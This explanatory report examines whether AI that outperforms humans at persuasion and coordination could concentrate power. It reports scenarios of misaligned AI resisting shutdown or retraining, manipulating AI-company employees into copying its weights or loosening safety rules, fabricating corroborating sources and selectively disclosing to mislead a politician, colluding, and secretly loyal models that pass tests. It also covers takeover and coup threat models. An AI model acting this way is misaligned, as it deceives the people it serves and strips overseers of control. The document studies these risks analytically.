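# Can AI systems that outperform humans at persuasion and coordination concentrate societal power?

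## What persuasion, coordination and power mean here

People gain power over others through force and wealth, and also by persuading and organising them. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of this persuading and organising. They answer voters' and donors' questions by text message, and work in teams that divide up long tasks. If AI systems become better than people at changing minds, organising joint action and finding weaknesses, control over information and organisations could become concentrated among a few people or in the AI systems themselves.

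Researchers disagree about how likely this is, partly because the evidence is mixed. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers. Linch (2026) accepts that result in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought. Linch still places AI's overall persuasive ability between a typical person's and a typical professional's, because AI persuasion has had much less visible effect on the world than the experiments would suggest.

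Experts also disagree about the future of AI in ways that no present experiment can settle. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts them by what they expect of very advanced AI. Some think its first developer will be able to overpower every rival. Others think humanity will lose control of it altogether. A third, more mixed group expects AI to take over much human work while the economic and political order stays recognisable, though some in this group still worry about mass manipulation and concentrated wealth. The first two groups largely agree about how powerful the technology will be, but disagree about whether its operators can keep control of it.

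### Terms

Persuasion, in the broad sense common in AI research, means changing what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. A canvasser who talks a shopper into a monthly donation has persuaded the shopper, and so has a chatbot that does the same by text message. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. A canvasser who invents a dying nephew to win the donation is manipulating the shopper.

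Some writers use "persuasion" only for honest argument. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of the research, Jones and Bergen (2024) prefer a broader sense that includes manipulation, because anyone told to change a person's mind is likely to mix honest and manipulative methods. They add that the two may not be clearly separable, since an advocate can mislead with carefully chosen facts. They define deception as manipulation that works by planting false beliefs, and call it strategic when a system can produce true statements but selectively produces false ones where its instructions or rewards favour them.

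How broadly persuasion is defined affects the answer to this report's question. Linch counts building relationships, capturing attention and even inventing new ideologies as persuasion. The experiments mostly measure something much narrower, a single written conversation on a set topic. AI could easily be better than humans at that but worse at other kinds of persuasion.

Coordination means many actors fitting their actions together to reach a result that none could reach alone. For example, a whole workforce can close a factory by staying at home, but one worker can't. Fifty copies of an AI program might coordinate by each rewriting one part of a large database so that the parts still fit together. Collusion is coordination among AI agents against the interests or instructions of the people they serve. Two AI pricing systems working for rival shops would be colluding if they settled on a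 high price that neither owner asked for.

Exploitation means finding and using weaknesses in people, software or rules. For example, a caller might pose as the IT department to get a password, or a company might split itself into small firms to stay under a reporting threshold.

Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, suggests measuring power by the relative ability to control people, institutions and situations, or to mobilise people and institutions for some activity. Two forms of power matter most for AI. Informational power is the ability to decide or shape what others see, believe and treat as settled. Engineers who decide how a popular news feed ranks stories have it, and so does a developer who chooses which positions a popular chatbot will argue for. Organisational power is the ability to direct the joint work of many people or machines, as a general directs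 an army.

Power concentration is a lasting shift of control to a few actors whom others can no longer check or remove. A party that wins a landslide gains a lot of power, but voters can remove it at the next election. If the party then captures the courts and the electoral commission so that no later vote can remove it, it has concentrated power.

### Language models, agents and misaligned systems

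A language model is a program that developers train on text, often hundreds of billions of words or more, to predict how people use language. Developers then train it further, for example by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, to produce the kind of chatbot most people know. Jones and Bergen explain that persuasive behaviour can enter at several points. The model learns to imitate the persuasive writing in its training text, a developer can reward it directly for changing people's minds, and a user can tell it to persuade.

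An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as browsing, writing or running code, towards a goal. Usually it is a language model inside a loop. The model reads the goal and proposes an action, other software carries the action out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. A chatbot asked to help with a petition drafts the text, while an agent could also look up addresses, send the messages and answer each person who writes back.

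A misaligned system is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Its "aims" are what its behaviour consistently works towards, whether or not it has anything like human intentions. For example, a developer may want true answers but reward the ones that raters find convincing. A false but plausible answer may then earn as much reward as a true one, so the system can learn to produce plausible answers whether or not they are true. Nobody intends harm in this example, whereas misuse means deliberately using a working system for a harmful end, such as writing scam emails.

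### Why control has needed other people

Rulers have no power of their own, on Sharp's account. They draw it from the society they govern, through six sources:

- authority, meaning people's belief that the rulers have a right to command
- the number of people who obey and help
- the skills and knowledge of those people
- habits of obedience, and a shared faith or sense of mission
- property, money, transport and means of communication
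- sanctions, meaning the punishments that rulers can inflict

All of these, including the last, depend to some degree on cooperation. A government that wants to punish its opponents needs police to arrest them and soldiers who will fire on a crowd, and both can hold back or mutiny. Workers can stop the economy, and officials can choose not to carry out instructions. If enough people do this for long enough, the rulers "become simply ordinary people". Firms and armies depend on cooperation in the same way, on a smaller scale. Staff who object to an order can refuse it, leak it to a newspaper or leave.

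Rulers do not need everyone's cooperation. Often one part of the population rejects them while another stays loyal and supplies the police. Refusal also has to be widespread and organised to succeed. Sharp stresses the importance of unions, churches, parties, villages and other bodies that can act independently of the state, because without them rulers can deal with their opponents one at a time. Coordination therefore helps those who resist power as well as those who hold it, and a technology that improved coordination for only one side would shift the balance between them.

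AI could weaken the dependence on cooperation in two ways. The first is persuasion. An actor who can persuade people to help gains the use of their labour and skills, and also gains authority, since authority exists only in people's beliefs. The second is replacing human helpers with machine labour. Sharp observed that rulers need more human help as their control becomes more extensive and detailed. A government that wanted to read every citizen's letters once needed thousands of clerks, any of whom might reveal what it was doing. With AI to do the reading, it might need a few dozen technicians. It would still need the people who run power stations and make computer chips, so its dependence on cooperation would shrink and shift to different people.

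At least one AI developer, Anthropic, addresses this possibility in the rules for its own model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it to refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic itself makes the request. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes this passage. The comparison is fair as a description of Claude's role, but a model's refusals are less independent than a soldier's because they come from training, which its developer can change.

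### A short history of the idea

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed an influential early version of the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists six "superpowers" that he said would help an AI take control of the world. One was social manipulation, which the AI could use to escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it wanted. The others were improving its own intelligence, strategy, hacking, technology research and making money. Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation.

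The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in a review that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large one in power. Bostrom had pointed to the small increase in brain size that gave humans command of the planet. Davis replied that a much larger, earlier increase in humans' animal ancestors had brought no such command.

In 2020 and 2021 the debate moved to internet forums and nearer-term technologies. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) expected public reasoning to worsen gradually, even without superintelligence. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) thought that harm could follow even if developers solved alignment in a narrow sense.

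Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the idea to a much larger audience on 25 October 2023. He predicted in a post, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, that AI would achieve "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and thought this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". By October 2025, he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

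At first, researchers had little evidence to test these predictions against. At the end of 2024, Jones and Bergen still thought it unclear whether language models could be significantly more persuasive than people. Much larger experiments followed from 2025. The largest contest between AI and human persuaders so far, by Hackenburg and colleagues, included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders when it could write at its normal speed and length.

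If "superhuman" means better than skilled people at the same task, AI systems are already superhuman at persuasion in short written conversations. Linch reserves the word for systems meaningfully better than the greatest human persuaders in several important respects, and doubts that any exist. Bostrom's standard is even harder to meet, because one system would have to outdo everyone else combined.

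### From skill to influence to control

Arguments about AI and power often fail to separate three claims: that AI is better than humans at a skill, that the skill gives it real-world influence, and that this influence becomes lasting control. Either of the first two claims can be true even if the one after it is false.

A charity whose chatbot raises more money per conversation than its best canvassers has an advantage in skill. Hackenburg and colleagues observed a very similar advantage when AI and professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 study bonus to Save the Children. This skill becomes influence only if the chatbot can reach people outside a paid study, who have not agreed to a ten-minute conversation and may ignore the message. The advantage also shrinks if rival charities deploy equally good chatbots. Even if the charity overcame these obstacles and doubled its income,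 it would not control anyone, because its donors could stop giving, its rivals could copy it and a regulator could close it down.

If one company supplies the chatbot to every charity, however, it could decide whose appeals its model will write and so gain leverage over all of them, even if they compete evenly with each other. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility for persuasion contests in general. Whether the leverage lasts depends on things that have little to do with persuasion, such as whether the charities can switch suppliers and whether the law limits what the company may refuse.

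Coordination can lead to power through the same steps. A team of AI agents may finish projects sooner than a human team and so win contracts for its owner. But the owner has lasting control only when customers and governments can no longer do without that team or replace it. Coordination can also increase control more directly, because an owner whose machines do the work of employees, officials or soldiers has less need to persuade anyone. Control could therefore grow even if AI persuasion turned out to be weak.

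The three claims need different kinds of evidence. Experimenters can measure skill by assigning people at random to talk to an AI or to a human. Any influence would appear in elections, markets and online platforms, where many other causes also affect the outcome. Nobody can run a controlled trial of lasting control over a society, so that claim has to rest on history, the study of institutions and reasoning about systems that do not exist yet.

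There are four views on how such AI systems could affect who holds power. One is that misaligned systems could gain power for themselves by persuading, paying or deceiving people into acting for them. Another is that power would go to the people, companies and governments that own or deploy the systems. Some writers think that control could shift without anyone seeking it, as people and institutions come to rely on AI for what they believe and how they work. Sceptics hold that better persuasion and coordination do not bring power, because limited attention, rival actors, law and material resources determine how much either can achieve. Someone can hold more than one of these views, since a government could use an AI system to entrench itself and later lose control of the system.

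## The case that misaligned systems could gain power through people

A misaligned AI system would often need people to act for it, or at least not to stop it. Some researchers therefore argue that such a system could gain power mainly by influencing people. Their argument has five premises:

1. An AI system has aims that its developers and users did not intend.
2. Influence over people would help it to achieve those aims, almost whatever they are.
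3. It can communicate with the people whose decisions matter.
4. Those people come to rely on it.
5. Their decisions then serve its aims.

The conclusion is only as likely as all five premises being true together. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole argument about a 33% chance.

The first premise is common to all arguments about misaligned AI seeking power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the general case in six premises that end in existential catastrophe. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several other versions, including Ajeya Cotra's argument that the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI would probably lead to loss of control unless developers take specific countermeasures.

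Of the premises about people, the fourth matters most, because "rely" can mean two things. Ministers rely on civil servants and still overrule them, so ordinary reliance would not make the fifth premise true. For that, people would have to act on the system's advice even when they could not check it independently or had stopped trying to.

### Bostrom's version

The best-known version of the first two premises comes from Bostrom (2012). In *The Superintelligent Will*, he defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could excel at all of these and have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal. Because the thesis is only about what is possible, it does not show that developers are likely to build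 a system with harmful aims. The first premise therefore needs further support, which later writers look for in how developers train AI.

His other thesis, instrumental convergence, supports the second premise. Some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The sand-counter can't count if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to keep running even if survival isn't one of its final goals. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from changing its goal, since a system retrained to write poetry would stop counting sand. People decide whether to switch off or retrain a system, so influencing them could help it avoid both. The reasoning applies best to goals that extend well into the future. A system whose only goal was to finish a short task might gain too little from influencing anyone to justify the effort.

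*Superintelligence 8* summarises the four-stage takeover described in Bostrom's later book. First, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. It then takes over most of that work and becomes vastly more intelligent. Next it prepares in secret, pretending to be nice and escaping human control if it needs to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people so that nobody can oppose it. Manipulating people matters most during the secret preparation, while they can still stop the system. The scenario therefore depends more on rapid self-improvement than on persuasion. Later writers have asked how far a less capable system could get, and such a system would need human cooperation for longer.

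### Manipulation inside an AI company

Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, apply the argument to the company that develops the system. They expect companies to use their most advanced models internally first, so employees would be the first people a misaligned system could influence. They define a manipulation attack as an attempt by the system to sway employees' decisions in ways that benefit the system and harm the employees or the company. They use "manipulation" unusually broadly, to cover bribes, threats and plausible arguments as well as deception.

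The paper makes three claims, the first of which is that a misaligned system would be likely to try to gain power through people. Its restrictions would consist largely of software, and security researchers consistently find that people are the weakest link in such systems. Influencing employees would therefore be an obvious way around the restrictions, and the system would be talking to employees in many roles. The paper also cites tests in which models deceived or blackmailed people.

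The second claim is that attacks on a company without specific defences would probably succeed within a few years. Models had already matched people in some persuasion experiments, and larger models did better. An AI does not tire, and it may know more about a technical question than the employee who has to approve its proposal. Competition between companies gives everyone a reason to hurry. Existing safeguards mostly check model-written code for sabotage, but an attempt to influence someone can look just like helpful advice.

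This second claim is a forecast. Dassanayake and colleagues concede that mid-2025 models probably could not sustain such a campaign in the real world. The experiments they cite also mostly tested models on members of the public, who had no particular reason to be suspicious. Employees of an AI company, by contrast, know that their model may be misaligned and can share their observations with colleagues.

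The third claim is that success could be catastrophic. Employees might help the system copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a computer outside the company, where it could run without supervision. Or they might gradually start to see safety rules as obstacles and loosen them. The rest of the argument relies on earlier work, which argued that an escaped system could copy itself across the internet and gather resources for attacks.

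This is the weakest part of the case, because an escaped system would still need computing power and money while people were trying to shut it down. But proponents argue that even modest probabilities of an attempt and of its success deserve serious attention when the possible harm is so large.

### The trusted adviser

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post from January 2026, considers AI that outperforms people at every job they can do remotely. In its scenario, the AI is an adviser that is nearly always right, and believing it is normally in people's interest. The danger there is the rare false claim, which looks just like the true ones. Many experiments on AI persuasion instead resemble a sales call, in which a stranger has one conversation to change someone's mind.

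In the main example, an AI falsely tells a busy politician that a longtime aide is secretly undermining her. She has good reason to listen to the AI. When she once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, her state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs and her approval rating collapsed. The AI then spent hours helping her recover. In the month after the accusation, several other sources seem to confirm it.

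| What reaches the politician | How AI is involved |
|---|---|
| Her chief of staff mentions that the aide has hardly been at work | The aide has been handing much of his work to his own AI |
| A think-tank report finds that the aide's foreign policy advice has been consistently misguided | AI fabricated the report |
| Constituents' emails demand action on an issue that the aide told her to ignore | AI wrote some of the emails, and algorithms amplified all of them |
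| The AI answers her request for evidence in the aide's favour | It offers her the weakest counterarguments available |

The chief of staff, the think tank and the constituents appear to be independent, but they all trace back in some way to the same AI. People rightly trust several independent sources more than one. Suppose the politician begins with a 2% suspicion that her aide is disloyal, then receives four reports, each three times as likely if he is disloyal as if he is loyal. If the reports are independent, her suspicion should rise to about 62%. If they all repeat one source, it should rise only to about 6%. She could reason correctly from the reports and still reach the wrong conclusion because she does not know they share a source.

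The author suspects that the AI could often succeed without lying, by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues that AI agents in general can change a decision through selective disclosure, even when every fact they disclose is true. Checking each fact would then not protect the politician, because she would also need to know what the AI had left out.

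The economics paper *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models the same problem with human advisers, where someone has to decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. Advisers can show that they are reliable only through their actions, so they have an incentive to build a reputation by being accurate and useful, and in some situations to exploit it later. An adviser with hostile aims would tell the truth for as long as keeping that trust was more valuable than lying today, so the first serious lie might come only when a decision was important enough to justify the risk. A good record is therefore evidence of competence, but a loyal adviser and a patient disloyal one could have the same record.

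The author thinks AI could persuade most people of something "slightly crazy", such as the aide's disloyalty, but could not convince them that 1 + 1 = 3.

In the comments on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, a critic compared AI to the technical advisers that governments already have. These advisers are often biased, for example towards exaggerating threats in their own field, and politicians sometimes trust them too much, but democracies have survived this. The author replied that human advisers have struggled to influence many decision-makers at once, and that politicians still did most of the thinking about whether to believe them. Neither limit would apply to an AI that summarised a politician's documents, briefed her staff and helped make her decisions. The critic agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to a sufficiently advanced system, but thought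 "persuasion" was the wrong word for deference to competence.

The critic is probably right about the word. An AI could gain this kind of influence without being any better than a good canvasser at changing minds in conversation. It would need to be useful, usually right and in control of much of what people read, and experiments with single conversations don't measure any of these things.

### Why a few people could be enough

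*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another forum post, began as a reply to a friend who thought the market for power is mostly efficient. On this view, when someone finds a new way to gain power, others notice, adapt and push back, so easy opportunities do not last. The author answered that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon gained enormous power anyway, and that an AI could help people with similar ambitions, supporting several at once and concentrating on those who made progress.

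This strategy would not require extraordinary persuasive skill. If a system tries to win over 20 well-placed people and has a 5% chance with each, its chance of winning over at least one is about 64%. Doubling its chance with each person to 10% would raise that figure to about 88%, but even the less persuasive system will probably succeed if it can keep trying. The calculation assumes that a failed attempt does not make later ones less likely to succeed. Society could adapt in ways that break this assumption. For example, if the third person warned the other seventeen, the system might never succeed.

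The historical examples show that one person can gain dictatorial power, but not that an outside backer could reliably pick that person in advance. The author concedes that most people with such ambitions fail, and that Lenin failed for years until war gave him an opportunity. A backer would improve its chances by supporting several people.

The author thinks a misaligned system's first and most obvious targets would be the leaders of AI companies. These leaders tend to expect AI to turn out well and, like other people, to favour things they helped to create. Their companies' models also write code that runs almost everywhere and talk with hundreds of millions of people. A modest edge in persuasion could be enough because the power would come from the leader's position. But the leader would still need engineers, directors and investors to cooperate, so the system would have to win them over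 too, or do without them.

*Levels of superpersuasion* raises the further difficulty that people often persuade each other by offering things in return that intelligence alone cannot supply, such as money, status or an exciting evening. Even a mediocre car salesman can offer a ride in a cool car. This seriously limits an AI that has only words, but it matters less for an AI that people trust as an adviser, because they already get better decisions from it and the success that follows.

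One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asked what a system would do with its power while it still needed people to run civilisation. Another reader replied that it would convince everyone that alignment was solved, speed up the deployment of robots and take over once the robots could do the work. In this scenario, the system needs persuasion only until machines can replace its human helpers.

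### Would people resist?

People often resist beliefs that would harm their interests. A politician who depends on her aide, for example, has good reason to resist an AI's claim that he is a traitor. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* counters that she also has a strong incentive to trust useful advice, whatever the particular claim. If she checks everything, she will move more slowly than rivals who don't, and may lose to them. Her staff will treat the AI as an authority and be surprised when she disagrees with it. The AI can also present most claims in a way that suits her, for instance as helpful to her re-election.

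Some experiments support this reply. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning problems and a chatbot they could choose to consult. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some problems and wrong on others. In one experiment, people who consulted it rejected only 20.0% of its wrong answers. Other participants, who earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right, rejected 42.3%. Payment and feedback together more than doubled the rejection rate, but people still followed most of the wrong answers.

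The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a study in which payment helped less. When people used an AI that was usually wrong, payment raised their accuracy from 9% to 16%, still well below the 27% that people reached without AI.

Neither study tests the objection directly, because the participants had no personal reason to disbelieve the chatbot. The trusted adviser gains influence because believing it is usually sensible. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary of Shaw and Nave's work, notes that deferring to AI may be entirely rational in well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people.

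*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on repeated conversations with an adviser, which bear more closely on trust that builds over time. When people received no feedback on the right answers, an AI that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. This strengthens the trusted-adviser argument in one respect, since an AI may not need a good record to win trust. But true claims were more persuasive than false ones when people could discuss them with the AI and were already confident of the right answer.

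The politician would rarely get clear feedback. If she dismissed her aide, she might never learn that he had been loyal. But she has worked with him for years, and may trust him enough to resist the AI's persuasion. The AI would probably have more success with a technical subject that she knew little about.

This reply is therefore convincing for claims that people cannot check and lose little by believing, but much less so when the system needs people to give up something they plainly value, such as their office. A misaligned system could avoid much of people's resistance if every decision it needed also looked good for the person making it.

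The author adds that the AI would have to succeed only occasionally, while people might have to be constantly vigilant. This is too pessimistic if a single exposed lie can destroy a reputation that took years to build. The risk then depends largely on whether anyone else, including a rival AI, can expose the lie.

### What the argument assumes

The adviser argument rests on a deliberate worst-case assumption about alignment. In this scenario, developers struggle to make models do what they want, and a model is already trying hard to persuade people of particular falsehoods. It might do so because it seeks power, or because a foreign state tampered with its training to make it secretly loyal, in which case the state would gain the power. The argument can therefore show what a misaligned system might achieve, but not how likely such a system is.

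Dassanayake and colleagues say unintended aims might survive training because training never selects against them or because the model learns to hide them. They also think current methods of showing that a system is trustworthy are largely insufficient. But a system with unintended aims could deceive a politician over a month only if it also pursued the same aim across many separate conversations, planned ahead and behaved well in the meantime. A chatbot that flatters its users is slightly misaligned, but it may have no plan.

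The story of the aide also depends on several AI systems working together, or on one system being behind everything the politician sees. This is easiest to imagine if she, her staff and the think tank all use the same model, whose copies could coordinate through shared documents. If they used models from rival companies, those models would have to collude, and the author leaves open whether they would. The few-targets argument depends less on collusion, because one system and one well-placed person might be enough. But that person would then hear fewer voices that seemed to confirm the system's advice.

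Finally, the argument depends on important people giving AI this role before anyone builds good checks on it. The author points out that governments are adopting AI quickly. In January 2026, for example, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the AI model Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. But an official can let AI summarise a bill without letting it judge her colleagues.

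A reader of *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* mentioned a British case that comes closer. Police banned Israeli fans from a football match, citing evidence that AI had made up, including a visit by the Israeli team that never happened. Officials had based a serious decision on AI output without checking it properly. But the mistake came to light, and the local police chief resigned.

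The argument about AI companies requires the fewest assumptions about AI adoption. Their employees can use a new model before anyone outside has access to it, so they could come to rely heavily on AI well before government officials do.

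## The case that power would go to those who own or deploy the systems

A completely obedient AI system could still concentrate power by carrying out the aims of whoever commanded it, faster and on a larger scale than human staff could. The argument therefore does not depend on the hardest premise of the case about misaligned systems, that a model secretly pursues its own ends. It requires only people who want more power and a reason why others could not match or check them. Making AI more obedient would not solve the problem and could make it worse, since an obedient system would also help someone who wanted to seize power.

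### Better access and control of supply

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could strengthen people who are already powerful. One is that large companies, political campaigns and governments can most easily obtain and deploy the most capable systems. They already spend heavily on changing minds, often with modest effects per message, and AI could make that spending more effective. Because AI outperformed expert persuaders as well as ordinary people, these organizations could use it to replace the professionals in their text campaigns.

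*Polarization by Design* (2025) presents an economic model of how such an elite might use cheaper persuasion. Persuading a whole population used to be slow and expensive, so even powerful governments mostly had to accept public opinion as it was. As persuasion becomes cheaper, the elite can increasingly choose what the public thinks. In the model, the elite often chooses to divide people, because it does not know which policies it will want in future and an evenly split public is easier to sway either way.

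The other way is to control supply, since the company that builds a model can decide which positions it will argue for. Suppose a town is voting on a new airport, and both campaigns use the same model. If the model produces fluent arguments for the airport but only a balanced summary when the opponents ask for theirs, the supporters get much better help. Giving everyone a subscription would not fix this, because the campaigns already have equal access. The supporters have not gained lasting power, because the supplier could favour their opponents next time.

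### A worked example

Economists often model a contest between two sides with a formula like this:

chance of winning = a^r / (a^r + b^r)

Here a is one side's strength, b is the other side's, and r is how sharply strength decides the outcome. If r is 0, strength makes no difference and each side has a 50% chance of winning. If r is 1, a side with twice the strength is twice as likely to win as the other side. If r is very large, the stronger side almost always wins, however small its advantage.

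*Persuasion as a Contest* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2009) showed that formulas of this kind can describe persuasion. In its model, two sides spend resources to produce evidence, and an audience such as a court updates its beliefs after seeing it.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations about political issues changed attitudes by 12.9 percentage points (pp) with AI and 8.3 pp with elite debaters. These figures could represent the two sides' strengths in the airport vote.

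| Situation | Strengths (pp) | Chances if r = 1 | Chances if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the supporters have AI | 12.9 and 8.3 | 61% to 39% | 79% to 21% |
| Both sides have the same AI | 12.9 and 12.9 | 50% to 50% | 50% to 50% |
| Both have the same AI, but it refuses to argue for the opponents, who use debaters | 12.9 and 8.3 | 61% to 39% | 79% to 21% |
| The opponents switch to a slightly weaker model | 12.9 and 12.0 | 52% to 48% | 55% to 45% |

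Equal access makes the contest even, but if the supplier refuses to serve the opponents, they are back where they were without AI. By choosing which side to refuse, the supplier can move the supporters' chance of winning between 39% and 61%, or between 21% and 79% if r is 3. This leverage depends on the gap between the supplier's model and the best alternative the refused side can find, so a supplier with close rivals has little of it. The last row illustrates this using an invented strength for the weaker model.

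The example is only an illustration, because nobody has measured r for contests like this and the people in the experiments heard from one persuader at a time, with no rival. The formula also assumes that both sides start out equally right and equally popular. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's model, the outcome depends on the truth and the audience's existing biases as well as resources, so a stronger advocate could still lose with a bad case. But in that model, the side that puts in more resources is certain to win when both sides know exactly what the audience already believes. If AI helped campaigns learn what their audiences believe, small advantages could become more decisive.

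### Do suppliers already favour some positions?

Models from different developers take different political positions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok's positions on contested topics were conservative on average and Mistral's were liberal. Claude refused to take a position in most of its answers, while GPT took positions readily and adapted them to the user's politics.

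A model may also argue better for one side than the other. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), researchers told a model to argue in spoken conversations that feminism had gone too far or had not gone far enough. It changed opinions more when it argued for "not far enough" and moved people in that direction even when it wasn't told to persuade them. When it argued for "too far", it often hedged or changed the subject. The researchers suspect that the instruction conflicted with a leaning the model acquired in training. The audience may also have found "too far" less convincing.

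Such a handicap is not inevitable. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that every model it tested could argue at full strength for a position it did not hold. The study's greater concern was with requests for advice. Depending on how people phrased the question, the models pulled those who disagreed with them towards the models' own positions without saying so. The pull was more than four times stronger on moral questions than on public policy. Someone who consults the same assistant for years could therefore drift towards its positions without knowing it was influencing them, whereas a user who meets an open refusal at least knows to look for another model.

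AI companies have an interest in how their models describe them. According to *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), some AI systems play down their own creators' controversies more than those of other companies. The paper compares AI companies to search engines, which people expect not to favour their own interests in the results.

These studies show that suppliers could influence arguments, but they mostly don't show that suppliers intend to, because a model can pick up a leaning that nobody chose. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, sees Grok as an exception. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she called it an overt attempt to make an AI system follow a political agenda.

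### AI-enabled coups

Someone who wants to seize power may not need to persuade the public. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers AI that surpasses top human experts at strategy, hacking, weapons design and persuasion, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Like Sharp, it observes that even dictators depend on other people's cooperation, then describes three developments that could let a small group do without it.

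One risk is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a single person. Suppose an army replaces soldiers with robots and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first. If the president orders them to close the parliament, they might obey where human soldiers would have refused. A leader could ask for this loyalty for ordinary reasons, such as efficiency, long before thinking of a coup.

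Loyalty could also be hidden. The head of an AI company might replace its researchers with obedient AI, then order that AI to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, until the armed forces bought systems that had it. Testing the systems by then might be too late, because they would have learned to pass the tests. Forethought judged in April 2025 that hiding such a loyalty in a prominent model would still be very difficult, partly because of the technical work required. But automating the research would remove the people most likely to notice.

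The third development is exclusive access to strategic ability. Rivals could keep each other in check if everyone had equally capable AI, but companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and would probably hold back the most dangerous abilities for longer. A chief executive or head of state could demand unrestricted use of those abilities. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president with sole access to such AI wins landslide elections through carefully targeted messages. He then stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power, claims emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature.

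Persuasion can matter in a military coup too, because coups often succeed by convincing people that they have already succeeded. In another scenario, most of an army relies on the same AI adviser, and a few officers hack it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support. Soldiers who would have resisted together now expect the others to go along, so they have little reason to resist alone, even if their opinion of the government hasn't changed.

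In most of the scenarios, however, those who own or deploy the AI gain power more through its obedient labour than through its persuasion. All the scenarios require AI far more capable than the models of early 2025, and most also require governments or armies to put it in charge of important work.

Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, objected that armies usually adopt new technology slowly. Hadshar replied that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years, and that she worried most about slow adoption followed by a sudden rush, because the army would have little practice at vetting AI. She added that coup leaders may not need to control the whole army, since a single battalion has sometimes taken over a country while other forces stood aside. Her reply shows that war could speed up adoption, but not how likely an army is to deploy robots without proper checks.

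### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar also thinks that power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In her main example, the United States still holds elections and everyone can vote. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates using AI from technology companies, and the AI favours candidates who approve of those companies. Most people have lost their jobs to AI and live on payments from the state, so they vote for whoever offers the largest payments. A handful of people decide foreign policy and investment and shape what the public believes, while voting has little effect on the most important decisions.

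Wealth matters in this account because AI makes it easier to turn money into work. Today, a billionaire who wants a large project done has to find thousands of people who have the right skills and are willing to help, and very large organisations are hard to run. With AI, the billionaire could pay for more copies of an AI system instead. People without jobs could no longer strike, and a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to keep those people content.

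Hadshar compares such a government to states that depend on oil revenue. She estimates that oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway may have stayed democratic because it already had strong institutions when it found oil. If so, other democracies might survive a similar change. But it may have stayed democratic because most of its revenue still came from other sources, which would be worrying if AI eventually provided nearly all of a government's income.

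Qureshi's main objection was that almost nobody wants this outcome, including most people who are powerful now. Hadshar agreed, but thought people might not notice in time to stop it, because change could be very fast, companies could keep their best models secret, and people might depend on AI to explain what was happening.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* illustrates this with a story about Apex, a fictional AI company that wants to merge with a rival. The president proposes blocking the merger. A government council, which gets all its AI from Apex, forecasts economic collapse if he does. Citizens ask their own AI advisers, which come from the same two companies, and hear that the merger is in the national interest. The proposal fails. Apex succeeds without an especially persuasive model because it supplies the advice that both the government and the public rely on.

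People might distrust AI on such questions, and Hadshar accepts that they would stop using a system whose bias was obvious. She thinks a biased system that is too useful to give up is the greater danger. She is more concerned about journalists, judges and others whose job is to check the powerful than about the general public.

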